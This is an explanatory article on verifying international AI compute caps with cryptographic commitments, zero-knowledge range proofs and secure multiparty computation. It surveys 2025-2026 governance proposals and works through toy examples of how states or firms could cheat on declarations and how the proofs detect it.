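# Checking compute caps with zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation

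## Compute caps and why the figures behind them are secret

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the AI computing capacity that a firm, a country or a group of them may hold, or may use in a given period. Companies train and run advanced AI systems on specialized chips, which they house by the tens of thousands in data centers, so a limit on chips is a rough limit on the scale of AI development. Outsiders also have some hope of checking such a limit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips are physical assets, which makes them easier to place under verifiable controls than data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI.

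Checking a cap normally means collecting figures on how many chips are in each data center and perhaps how many hours they ran. Firms and governments want to keep those figures secret, often from the parties who need convincing. Cryptographic methods can prove a fact about numbers without revealing them, and can add up numbers held by parties who distrust each other. With these methods, a declarer (the firm or state that submits the figures) could convince a verifier (whoever needs assurance about the cap) that a total is low enough while keeping every figure behind it hidden.

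### What a cap can limit

The simplest cap limits the number of chips an owner may hold, whatever the owner does with them. Chips differ widely in speed, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which counts Nvidia's H100 chip as 1 and gives every other chip an agreed weight relative to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the unit as 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

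A cap can also limit use over a period. One unit is the GPU-hour, a single AI chip running for an hour. GPU-hours convert into H100-hours by the same weights. Another unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step on two numbers. An H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at its theoretical top speed.

The number of chips a country holds doesn't determine how much it uses them, because chips can stand idle. Suppose a country holds 260,000 H100-equivalents, which can supply at most 87.4 million H100-hours over two weeks (336 hours). A cap of 300,000 on holdings would let it run every chip day and night. A cap of 50 million H100-hours every two weeks would let it keep all the chips but run them only 57% of the time.

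Even so, checking a cap on chip use depends on knowing the number of chips. A log of chip-hours can be incomplete, and the obvious way to find the gap is to multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period and compare the result with the log. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as compute accounting. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets a verifier test the entries, and then shows that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a violation.

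### Who has proposed limits, and where the proposals stand

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, is one of the strictest proposals of its kind. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At top speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations and about a week to reach 10^22. A country with 260,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in a little over an hour, though no real training run sustains that speed. The draft limits single runs and single clusters but sets no national total. To enforce it, however, the member states would have to locate existing chips and track new ones,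 which would give them something close to a national count.

The proposals of late 2026 start from disclosure. In November, Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, asked AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, with third-party auditors checking the reports. A cap would need little more, and one of his examples limits AI research and development to 10% of compute. A week later, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) set out a procedure in which the company logs every workload in GPU-hours, converts the hours to a common unit, sorts the workloads into research that improves AI capabilities and everything else, and publishes the split, for example every two weeks.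 In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. A cap of this kind depends on what each chip-hour was used for, so it requires a more demanding proof than a cap on total compute.

On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum, which organizes talks between Chinese and Western scientists, published a paper on the same problem between states. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) group the available methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They say some methods are more mature than others, and call for more research and testing and for work with the public authorities on both sides.

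None of this is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. Pressure for some kind of slowdown has grown a good deal since. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Anthropic's chief executive went further and called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Days later Leicht and Singer (2026) reported in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry had not agreed on what a slower pace would mean, that President Trump had indicated he was not interested, and that China's foreign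 ministry had called the appeal fearmongering. The allocation of compute was one of several candidates for defining a slower pace. Singer thought the Chinese position might change once Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

The two governments have moved a little since then. At the end of September they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in late November the two presidents agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how that would work.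 A limit on compute would be a different and much more intrusive promise than either of these.

So far, the companies' own steps have restricted timing more than compute. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also said it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

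### Why the figures are secret

A competitor can use the figure for one data center to learn how much capacity a company can sell or train on, and can compare it with last year's figure to see how fast that capacity is growing. Someone who works on data center deals for a large technology company told the newsletter Slow Boring that firms treat some of this information as trade secrets, and that the team knew only roughly what its competitors were doing and wanted them to know just as little in return. Amazon will not give the exact addresses of its big cloud cluster in Northern Virginia, for security reasons. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) reports that large technology companies have asked land sellers and public officials to sign non-disclosure agreements about new projects. The stakes are higher for a state, since an adversary could use a list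 of sites and their capacities to choose targets, and a jump at one site may point to a military program. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness that would demonstrate its compliance would also make it less safe.

The size of large sites in open countries is already only partly secret. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Google Omaha* that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings, and what is known about chip supply and efficiency. But Epoch AI also warns that images can leave the owner of the chips and the user of the site unclear, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes public information on such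 facilities as often incomplete or opaque. So rivals can often learn that a big site exists and roughly how big it is, but it is much harder for them to learn the exact chip count or who is using the site for what. An estimate from cooling equipment also could not settle whether a country holds 290,000 or 310,000 H100-equivalents, which is the sort of dispute a cap of 300,000 would produce.

### Commitments, proofs and joint computation

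These checks rely mostly on three ideas from cryptography. The first is a *commitment*, a published value that fixes a secret number without showing it. A simple way to make one is with a hash function, a standard routine that turns any text into a short string of characters. In practice, nobody can run the routine backwards or find a second text that gives the same string. The declarer takes its figure, say 45,000, adds a long random string, hashes the two together and publishes the result. Without the random string, a rival could hash every whole number up to a million, which takes a laptop about a second, and see which one matches. If the declarer later reveals the figure and the random string, anyone can repeat the hash and confirm that the figure is the original one. Cryptographers call such a commitment hiding, because it doesn't reveal the figure, and binding, because the declarer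 cannot change the figure later. Hashes have one serious drawback for checking a cap, which is that nobody can combine the hashes of two numbers into a hash of their sum.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In a standard classroom example, a color-blind verifier holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. Her friend wants to convince her that the colors differ without telling her which is which. The verifier puts the balls behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. Because the friend can see the colors, the friend answers correctly every time. If the balls were the same color, the friend could only guess, and would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the verifier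 has good reason to believe that the colors differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red. The example also illustrates *soundness*, which means that in practice no one can produce a passing proof of a false statement. Proofs about numbers use algebra instead of balls, and the prover can usually send the whole proof as a single file. For a compute cap, the statement might be that the numbers inside a set of published commitments add up to no more than 300,000.

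*Secure multiparty computation* (MPC) lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs without showing the inputs to each other. In a simple version, each party splits its number into random-looking pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. A single piece reveals nothing about the original number. Each party then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the subtotal, and the subtotals add up to the joint total.

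### One declarer or several

A cap needs different tools depending on who knows the figures. Two invented examples are Country A, a state with four data centers, and a group of three firms, X, Y and Z, that have agreed to share a single cap.

| Declarers | Holdings in H100-equivalents | Total | Cap | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (four facilities) | 120,000; 80,000; 45,000; 15,000 | 260,000 | 300,000 | 40,000 |
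| Firms X, Y and Z (one joint cap) | 90,000; 110,000; 60,000 | 260,000 | 300,000 | 40,000 |

Headroom is the cap minus the true total. The numbers are small by 2026 standards. Google's Omaha site, which Epoch AI projects will reach 904,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, would alone take up two thirds of either cap.

Country A knows all four of its figures and can add them up itself, but it has to convince the verifier that they total no more than 300,000. It publishes a commitment to each figure and a proof that the hidden figures stay within that limit. The verifier can check the proof at any time, and nobody else has to take part. Two rival states that each accept a cap can prove their compliance to each other in the same way. Harack and colleagues note that under some agreements every state both shows its own compliance and checks its peers'.

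The three firms cannot do the same, because none of them knows all three numbers, so none can write a proof about their sum. They could split the cap into equal shares of 100,000 and each prove that it stays within its share, but Firm Y, with 110,000, would fail even though the three together are 40,000 under the cap. They could negotiate unequal shares, but the bargaining would reveal a good deal about who is large and who is growing, and they would have to renegotiate whenever one of them expanded. They could also give their figures to an outsider all three trusted. If there is no such outsider, they need MPC, which gives them the joint answer without any firm revealing its total.

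Firms also have a legal reason to be careful about sharing these figures. Leicht mentions the argument that the US government could use antitrust law to stop AI companies from coordinating, and that argument would be easier to make if competitors exchanged exact capacity figures. Rival states under a shared cap face the same problem, but with national security at stake instead of market share.

### What the figures rest on

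All of these methods show that the submitted numbers are within the cap, but they cannot show that the numbers are true or complete. Suppose Country A also runs a fifth data center with 50,000 H100-equivalents and leaves it out. Its real total is 310,000, which is 10,000 over the cap. The four commitments still add up to 260,000, and the proof passes. The cryptography has worked correctly, since soundness concerns the numbers inside the commitments and the fifth facility has no commitment. Country A could get the same result by reporting 120,000 for a site that holds 170,000.

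Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verifier's task along this line in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND. The first part concerns the compute that a state declares, which they would prefer states to declare through technologies that protect confidentiality. The second is to make sure that nothing is undeclared, by fully accounting for the known data centers and checking that nobody has hidden ones. Cryptographic totals help only with the first part. Lifland thinks the second decides whether any scheme for slowing AI works, because the obvious way to defeat one is to do the forbidden work on chips that the auditors do not effectively monitor.

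The low-tech way to check known sites is to send people. Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They think this could begin immediately, given physical access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also proposes inspectors who work on site alongside staff and can question them, as in nuclear power plants and banks.

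Hidden sites are harder to monitor. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret buildings, since the supply chain is narrow, covert data centers may be difficult to detect, and developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites. Scher and colleagues would add national intelligence, monitoring of power consumption, inspections on demand and whistleblowers. They doubt that voluntary declarations would ever be enough, because China and the United States will each assume that the other is hiding chips. Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programs and interviews need relatively little preparation, while monitoring devices on or beside the chips will probably remain possible to circumvent until much more research is done.

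The less headroom a country has under the cap, the more exact the inputs have to be. Dean and Larsen estimate that strong auditing could hold the error in a company's disclosure to about 6%, even if the company is trying to cheat. Their estimate is for how companies divide their compute, and a count of chips might have a larger or smaller error. If the 6% did apply, the error on Country A's 260,000 would be 15,600, well within its headroom of 40,000. If Country A held 290,000, the error would be 17,400 and the headroom only 10,000, so even a flawless proof would leave the verifier unsure whether the country was over the cap.

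Commitments let inspectors check one site's figure while the others stay hidden, which a confidential letter to the verifier would not. Country A must commit to all four figures before anyone knows which site the inspectors will visit. It then opens only the chosen site's commitment to the inspectors, who count the chips there. If one of the four figures is false, a visit to one site picked at random has a one in four chance of finding it.

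## Adding up hidden figures with homomorphic commitments

To check Country A's total, the verifier has to turn four published commitments into one commitment to their sum, which hashes do not allow. The usual tool is a formula from a paper on splitting secrets among several people. Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, wanted each person to be able to check their piece without learning anything about the secret. To commit to a number x, the declarer picks a random number r and publishes

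C = g^x · h^r

Here g and h are public numbers that everyone uses, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g equals h. The declarer opens the commitment by revealing x and r, as it would with a hashed one.

The factor h^r serves the same purpose as the random string in a hashed commitment. If the declarer published only g^x, a rival could find x by trying possible values.

### Why multiplying commitments adds the numbers

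Multiplying two powers of the same number adds their exponents, so g^a · g^b = g^(a+b). Take two commitments, C₁ = g^x₁ · h^r₁ and C₂ = g^x₂ · h^r₂, multiply them and group the powers of g and the powers of h:

C₁ · C₂ = (g^x₁ · g^x₂) · (h^r₁ · h^r₂) = g^(x₁+x₂) · h^(r₁+r₂)

The right-hand side is itself a commitment to x₁ + x₂, with randomness r₁ + r₂. The commitment is homomorphic because someone who knows none of the four secret numbers can do the multiplication.

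The arithmetic takes place modulo a prime number, which means dividing by the prime after each step and keeping only the remainder. A toy version uses the prime 23, with g = 2 and h = 3:

- The commitment to 4 with randomness 3 is 2^4 · 3^3 = 432, which leaves a remainder of 18.
- The commitment to 5 with randomness 6 is 2^5 · 3^6 = 23,328, which leaves 6.
- The product of the two is 18 · 6 = 108, which leaves 16.
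- The commitment to 9 with randomness 9 is 2^9 · 3^9 = 10,077,696, which also leaves 16.

The exponents in this example wrap around at 11, like hours on an 11-hour clock, because both 2^11 and 3^11 leave a remainder of 1 and the powers then repeat. This makes 10 and −1 equivalent, and commitments to 6 and 7 multiply into a commitment to 2. As *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025) points out, every homomorphic commitment with a finite number of possible values must wrap around somewhere. Real systems wrap around at about 10^77, far above any honest chip count. But −50,000 is still a valid exponent, so a declarer could use a negative entry to lower its total unless it must also prove that no entry is negative.

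Real systems also tend to replace remainders with points on an elliptic curve, which give the same security with much smaller numbers. Mathematicians write combining points as addition, so the formula becomes C = xG + rH, and multiplying commitments becomes adding points. Each commitment takes about 32 bytes.

### Hiding and binding

Like a hashed commitment, a Pedersen commitment is both hiding and binding, but the two guarantees differ in strength. It hides its number even from someone with unlimited computing power. In the toy example the value 18 came from the number 4, but 2^7 · 3^4 also leaves 18, so it could just as well have come from 7. In fact every possible number fits, each with exactly one value of the randomness:

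| Number inside | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness that gives 18 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

If the declarer picked its randomness evenly from the 11 values, 18 was equally likely whatever the hidden number was, so a rival who sees 18 learns nothing about that number. *Automated Cryptographic Analysis of the Pedersen Commitment Scheme* (2017) gives computer-assisted proofs of this property and of binding.

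The guarantee holds only if each r is properly random and used once. If Country A reused the same r for one site in two successive declaration rounds, a rival could divide the new commitment by the old one. This would cancel h^r and leave g raised to the change in the chip count, which the rival could find by trial. If software stretches a short seed into all the values of r, the secrecy of the figures also depends on the security of the seed and the software.

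Binding is weaker because other openings always exist, and it depends on the declarer being unable to find them. The table shows that a declarer who committed to 4 could later claim 7 by giving the randomness as 4 instead of 3. To find such an opening, the declarer would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which means finding the exponent a for which g^a = h. In the toy example, trial and error gives a = 8, since 2^8 = 256 leaves a remainder of 3. At the sizes used in practice, no known method would let an ordinary computer find a in a feasible time.

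Pedersen proved that cheating is at least as hard as solving this problem. Anyone who can open one commitment both as x with randomness r and as x′ with randomness r′ can compute the exponent that nobody is supposed to be able to find, a = (x − x′) / (r′ − r). For example, the two openings of 18 give (4 − 7) / (4 − 3) = −3, which is 8 on the 11-hour clock. Conversely, someone who knows a can open any commitment of their own as any number.

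No commitment scheme can be both hiding and binding against unlimited computing power. If several numbers fit a commitment, a cheater with enough computing power can open it to a different number, and if only one number fits, an observer with enough computing power can find it. *A Formal Analysis of the MimbleWimble Cryptocurrency Protocol* (2021) prefers unconditional hiding for a private currency, because anyone who later broke the hiding could read every past transaction. The same reasoning applies to a state that must leave its commitments on public record for years.

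### Country A's declaration

For each facility, Country A picks fresh randomness and publishes one signed commitment, labeled with the facility and the declaration round. The verifier then multiplies the four commitments together.

| Facility | Secret figure | Secret randomness | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,000 | r₁ | C₁ = g^120,000 · h^r₁ |
| 2 | 80,000 | r₂ | C₂ = g^80,000 · h^r₂ |
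| 3 | 45,000 | r₃ | C₃ = g^45,000 · h^r₃ |
| 4 | 15,000 | r₄ | C₄ = g^15,000 · h^r₄ |
| All four | 260,000 | R = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ | P = C₁ · C₂ · C₃ · C₄ |

Country A then opens only P, by revealing 260,000 and R. The verifier computes g^260,000 · h^R and checks that it equals the product.

This reveals only the sites' total. Suppose a rival guesses that the real split is 100,000, 100,000, 40,000 and 20,000. For each site, exactly one value of the randomness makes the guess fit the published commitment. Those four values add up to R because the guessed figures have the same total as the real ones. The same is true of every split that adds up to 260,000, so the rival has no reason to prefer one over another.

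*Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (2010) uses much the same procedure for electricity bills. It keeps the meter readings inside Pedersen commitments, combines the commitments and opens only the result. Raising a commitment to a public exponent multiplies the hidden number by that exponent, so the scheme can also apply a price per unit.

The number of commitments reveals the number of facilities. Country A could hide that number by adding decoys, which are commitments to zero that look like all the others. The bank ledger in *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions* (Yeoh, Boddu and colleagues, 2026) does this to conceal which accounts take part in a transfer. Under a compute cap, decoys would hinder inspections. If one of Country A's four real figures were false, adding 16 decoys would cut the chance of a random draw finding it from one in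 four to one in 20. Inspectors could keep drawing until they hit a real site, but each draw that missed would expose a decoy.

If two states each declare under a cap, Country B could copy Country A's four commitments and publish them as its own without knowing what is inside. When Country A opened its total, Country B could repeat the same two numbers and pass the same check. To prevent this, each state attaches a zero-knowledge proof, tied to its own name, that it knows the number and the randomness in each commitment. Country B cannot produce this proof for a commitment it copied. The proof adds about a hundred bytes.

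Opening P tells the verifier that Country A has exactly 40,000 H100-equivalents of headroom, which is more than the verifier needs to know. Without opening P, the verifier can compute a commitment to the headroom by dividing g^300,000 by P. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes software that does this with a customer's order and its limit, so that one AI agent can show another that the order is allowed without revealing the amount. *Xiezhi* (Deng and Clark) uses a similar relation to show that a cryptocurrency exchange can repay its customers, by checking that the commitment to its assets equals the commitment to its debts times the commitment to its surplus. In both cases, a range proof must also show that the hidden difference is zero or more.

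### What a quantum computer would change

A large enough quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem with Shor's algorithm. It could not reveal old figures, because every possible number fits every commitment. But a declarer who used it to find a could cheat by taking a commitment to x with randomness r, choosing any other number x′, and opening the commitment as x′ with randomness r′ = r + (x − x′)/a. In the toy example, where a = 8, a commitment to 4 with randomness 3 could also be opened as 7 with randomness 4.

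If Country A had such a machine and really held 310,000 H100-equivalents, it could open its total as 290,000. It could also wait for inspectors to count the chips at one site and then open that site's commitment to whatever number they had found, so committing before the draw would no longer prove anything. One run of the machine would be enough. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) explains that g and h are fixed, so whoever had run the machine could reuse the exponent linking them on an ordinary computer, or sell it.

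The timing is less strict than it is for encryption. A cheater needs the exponent by the time it opens the commitment, so a total that a verifier checked before any machine could compute the exponent remains valid. Verifiers would have to change schemes before the first such machine appears, and after that they should treat any older unopened commitment as worthless. It would be hard to know when to switch, because the governments most likely to build such a machine early and keep it secret include those that a compute cap would bind.

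Estimates of the size of the machine required have fallen fast. Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) could break a standard 256-bit elliptic curve in about 20 minutes, nearly 20 times fewer qubits than earlier estimates. IonQ estimates 20,000 qubits and just under 26 days for its slower trapped-ion machines. In October 2026 the French start-up Alice & Bob estimated about 29,600 qubits and 62 minutes for its own type of hardware, according to the Ukrainian news report *Вчені оцінили злом криптографії біткоїна квантовим компʼютером в 62 хвилини* (InternetUA, 2026). InternetUA adds that no machine with the necessary properties exists yet.

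Old figures could still leak if someone obtains the randomness. Babbush and colleagues give the example of private transactions in the cryptocurrency Litecoin, which hide amounts in Pedersen commitments. The sender and receiver derive the randomness from a key exchange that a quantum computer could break, and anyone who has the randomness can find the amount by trying possible values. Country A's figures would be safe as long as r₁ to r₄ never left the country. If it opened one site to inspectors, handing over that site's randomness in person would be safer than sending it over an ordinary encrypted link, which a rival might record and decrypt later.

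### ElGamal, encryption, lattices and hashes

An ElGamal commitment reverses the two guarantees. The declarer publishes g^r next to g^x · h^r, which fixes the randomness. In the toy example the pair is 8 and 18. Only randomness 3 gives 8, so only the number 4 fits, and no computer of any kind could open the pair as 7. But a quantum computer could work out the 3 and read the 4. Litecoin's private transactions include an option to switch from Pedersen to ElGamal commitments if quantum computers arrive, which would protect the money supply but sacrifice privacy. A state under a compute cap would probably not accept that loss of privacy, because a rival could store its commitments today and read every site's figure later.

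Additively homomorphic encryption has the same weakness in its common forms, and it also requires someone to hold a secret key. Anyone can combine two encrypted numbers into an encryption of their sum, and whoever holds the key can decrypt the result. If the verifier holds the key, it can also decrypt each facility's figure. If Country A holds it, Country A has to decrypt the total and prove that it did so honestly, which is more work than opening a commitment. Encryption is more useful when the person who needs to read a number is not the one who hid it. In the ledger designed by Yeoh and colleagues at JPMorganChase, a bank must be able to read the amount that another bank sent it, so the commitments let an account's owner extract the value with a secret key.

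Their ledger uses lattice commitments, which can still be added together and which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. The basic version multiplies a public grid of random numbers, A, by a secret list of small numbers, s, and publishes the result, t = A · s, modulo a fixed number. Adding two such results gives A · (s₁ + s₂), so the sums work as before. Binding depends on a different problem. Nguyen explains in *Towards Fast Verification* that a cheat would have to find a list of small numbers, not all zero, that gives zero when multiplied by A. The numbers have to be small because the problem is easy with large ones. Every addition makes them a bit larger, so the designers have to decide in advance how many commitments anyone may add together, which is no obstacle for a country with a few hundred data centers.

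Lattice commitments still can't make both hiding and binding hold against unlimited computing power. The scheme in *More efficient commitments from structured lattice assumptions*, by Baum, Damgård and colleagues, can make either one hold against practically unlimited computing power, but it is most efficient when both rest on the hardness of lattice problems. A state worried about its records should choose the version with stronger hiding, even though it is less efficient. Lattice schemes also need more data. *Practical Product Proofs for Lattice Commitments*, by Attema, Lyubashevsky and Seiler, improved on a scheme in which just proving knowledge of the committed values took 7 kilobytes, against about a hundred bytes for Pedersen's. Yeoh and colleagues got a whole transaction down to 1.87 kilobytes per asset by packing 1,024 assets together. Such sizes matter to a public blockchain with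 millions of transactions, but they would matter little to Country A, which would be sending four figures every few weeks.

Plain hashes also hold up well against known quantum attacks, and a declarer can still use them if it proves the addition separately. Babbush and colleagues used a similar method to support their estimate without publishing the attack. They committed to their quantum circuit with a SHA-256 hash and released a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof that the hashed circuit works. Country A could hash its four figures and prove in the same way that they add up to no more than 300,000, but this would take much more computation than four multiplications.

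## Proving that the total is under the cap with range proofs

A country can commit to figures that add up correctly and still be over the cap. Suppose Country A honestly declares all five of its data centers, for a total of 310,000, then adds a commitment to −50,000 for a sixth that doesn't exist. The six commitments multiply to a commitment to 260,000, and when Country A opens the total, the verifier's check passes.

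Anyone who sees only the commitments can't tell the −50,000 from the other entries. Inspections are also less likely to expose this cheat than to expose a false figure, because inspectors who visit all five real sites will find exactly the chips Country A committed to. They catch the cheat only if they draw the sixth entry, and Country A can make that less likely by adding decoys.

Private cryptocurrencies have the same problem. Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a survey of range proofs, that a sender who could commit to negative amounts could create coins from nothing. Someone with 5 coins could pay out 100 and −95, and the hidden amounts would still add up to 5.

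### What Country A has to prove

Country A needs to show both that every entry is zero or more and that its headroom is zero or more. With the −50,000 in the list, a check on the headroom alone would pass, because the headroom comes to 40,000. With only the five honest entries, a check on the entries alone would pass, because they are all positive, even though the headroom is −10,000.

The verifier gets the commitment to the headroom by dividing g^300,000 by the combined commitment P:

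D = g^300,000 / P = g^300,000 / (g^260,000 · h^R) = g^40,000 · h^(−R)

The cap and P are both public, so Country A can't tamper with D. But it knows that D contains 40,000 and the randomness −R, so it can prove things about D without opening P, which would reveal the 40,000.

A range proof shows that a committed number lies between two limits, usually zero and just below some power of two. The upper limit is needed even to rule out negative numbers, because exponents wrap around. In a real system, −50,000 is the same as a positive number of about 10^77, which a range proof rejects only because the range ends far below it.

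If each entry can have up to 32 binary digits, the largest is about 4.3 billion, which is more than enough for one data center. A million such entries would add up to only about 4 × 10^15, so the total can't wrap around, and a negative headroom ends up near the top of the clock, far outside the range. Country A should use the same number of digits for every site. A proof's length depends on the number of digits, so a shorter proof for a smaller site would reveal its rough size.

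Range proofs can also have a nonzero lower limit. Christ and colleagues explain that to prove a hidden number x lies between u and v, the prover shows that x − u and v − x are both in the standard range. This method would also let a treaty set a limit for each facility.

### A range proof by hand

Suppose the cap is 9 in the toy system modulo 23, with g = 2, h = 3 and exponents that wrap around at 11. Country A has committed to a total of 4 with randomness 3, which gives the commitment 18. The verifier computes 2^9 = 512, which is 6 modulo 23, and divides it by 18. The result is D = 8, because 18 · 8 = 144 is also 6 modulo 23. Country A then has to prove that the number committed to in D, which is 9 − 4 = 5, lies between 0 and 7.

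It starts by writing 5 in binary as 101, meaning one 4, no 2 and one 1, and commits to each digit separately:

| Place value | Digit | Randomness | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 2^1 · 3^7 leaves 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 2^0 · 3^5 leaves 13 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 2^1 · 3^6 leaves 9 |

The verifier can now check that the digits give the number in D. Raising a commitment to a power multiplies the number inside by that power, so 4 · 13² · 9⁴ is a commitment to 1 + 2·0 + 4·1 = 5. Here 13² leaves 8 and 9⁴ leaves 6, and 4 · 8 · 6 = 192 leaves 8, which equals D. Country A chose the three random numbers so that 7 + 2·5 + 4·6 = 41 would match D's randomness, −3. Both are 8 on the 11-hour clock.

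This check doesn't yet prove that the total is under the cap, because a "digit" of −1 or 50 would also pass. Country A must also show that each digit is 0 or 1, without revealing which. A commitment to 0 is a power of h, since g^0 = 1, and a commitment to 1 becomes a power of h when divided by g. So for each digit commitment C, Country A must prove that it knows the exponent of h for either C or C/g.

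A Schnorr proof is the standard way to prove knowledge of an exponent. To show that it knows the r in Y = h^r, the prover picks a random w and sends a = h^w. The verifier replies with a random number e, called the challenge. The prover answers z = w + e·r, and the verifier checks that h^z = a · Y^e. The random w hides r. A prover who could answer two different challenges e and e′ after sending the same a could compute r from the answers z and z′, as r = (z − z′)/(e − e′). So for any given a, a prover who doesn't know r can answer at most one challenge.

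But anyone who knows the challenge e in advance can pass without knowing r, by picking any z and computing a = h^z / Y^e. The either-or proof uses this trick. Country A runs one Schnorr proof for C and another for C/g, and it may choose one of the two challenges itself as long as the two add up to the verifier's number. It uses the challenge it chose to fake the false proof, and the verifier's number then determines the challenge for the true one.

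For the middle digit, C is 13 and C/g is 18 (since 2 · 18 = 36 leaves 13). Country A knows that 13 = 3^5, so it has to fake the proof for 18:

- For 18, it picks the challenge 4 and the answer 2, and works backwards to a = 3² / 18⁴, which gives 8.
- For 13, it picks w = 6, so a = 3^6, which leaves 16.
- It sends both values of a, and the verifier picks the challenge 7.
- The challenge for 13 must therefore be 7 − 4 = 3, and the answer is 6 + 3·5 = 21, or 10 on the clock.
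- The verifier confirms that 3 + 4 = 7, that 3^10 and 16 · 13³ both leave 8, and that 3² and 8 · 18⁴ both leave 9.

Both proofs pass, and the verifier can't tell which one Country A faked. If the digit had been 2, Country A would have had to fake both proofs and fix both challenges before hearing the verifier's number. This would have succeeded one time in 11 here, and about one time in 10^77 in a real system. Gopalakrishna tried the attack on his software by planting a digit of 2 and making 2,000 random attempts to forge a proof, all of which failed. He presents this as a test of the code, since the security comes from the mathematics.

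Three digits that are each 0 or 1 can only make a number from 0 to 7, so the proof is complete. A fourth digit would let −1 pass as a legitimate number, because four digits can make any number up to 15, and on a clock with 11 positions −1 is the same as 10 (8 + 2).

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

The proof as described requires a verifier who takes part and picks challenges at random. Every state that wanted assurance would have to question Country A separately. A recording of one exchange would convince nobody else, because the two sides could have agreed on the challenges beforehand.

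The Fiat-Shamir method lets Country A produce the proof without a conversation. Country A computes the challenge by hashing its commitments together with the values of a that it would have sent. It can't work backwards from the challenge, because changing any value of a changes the hash, and so the challenge. It could keep trying different values until it got a convenient challenge. This would take about 11 attempts in the toy system, but is infeasible when there are 10^77 possible challenges. The proof is a file that any state can check at any time.

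Country A must hash the statement it is proving, meaning the commitment and the range. Otherwise a cheat can prove false statements, as Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2018) warn in *Bulletproofs*; an earlier version of their paper contained this mistake. Gopalakrishna's software also hashes the identities of both parties, the version of the limit and a fresh number for each request. When he presented a valid proof under a different version of the limit, the software rejected it. Under a compute cap, the hash should also include the country's name, the cap and the declaration round.

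### Bulletproofs

Proving each digit separately is simple, but the proofs are large. In Gopalakrishna's version, the proof for one 32-digit number takes 28.3 kilobytes. Smaller proofs existed before 2018, at about 3.8 kilobytes for 64 digits, but their size still grew in proportion to the number of digits. Bünz and colleagues designed the Bulletproofs method for private cryptocurrency payments. Its proofs grow far more slowly, and its setup needs no secret values.

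It starts with the same digits but puts the whole list into one commitment, with a separate public base for each position. Country A also commits to a second list, in which every digit is lower by one. A digit is 0 or 1 exactly when its product with its partner in the second list is zero. For 5, the lists are (1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 0), and every product is zero. A digit of 2 would give 2 · 1 = 2.

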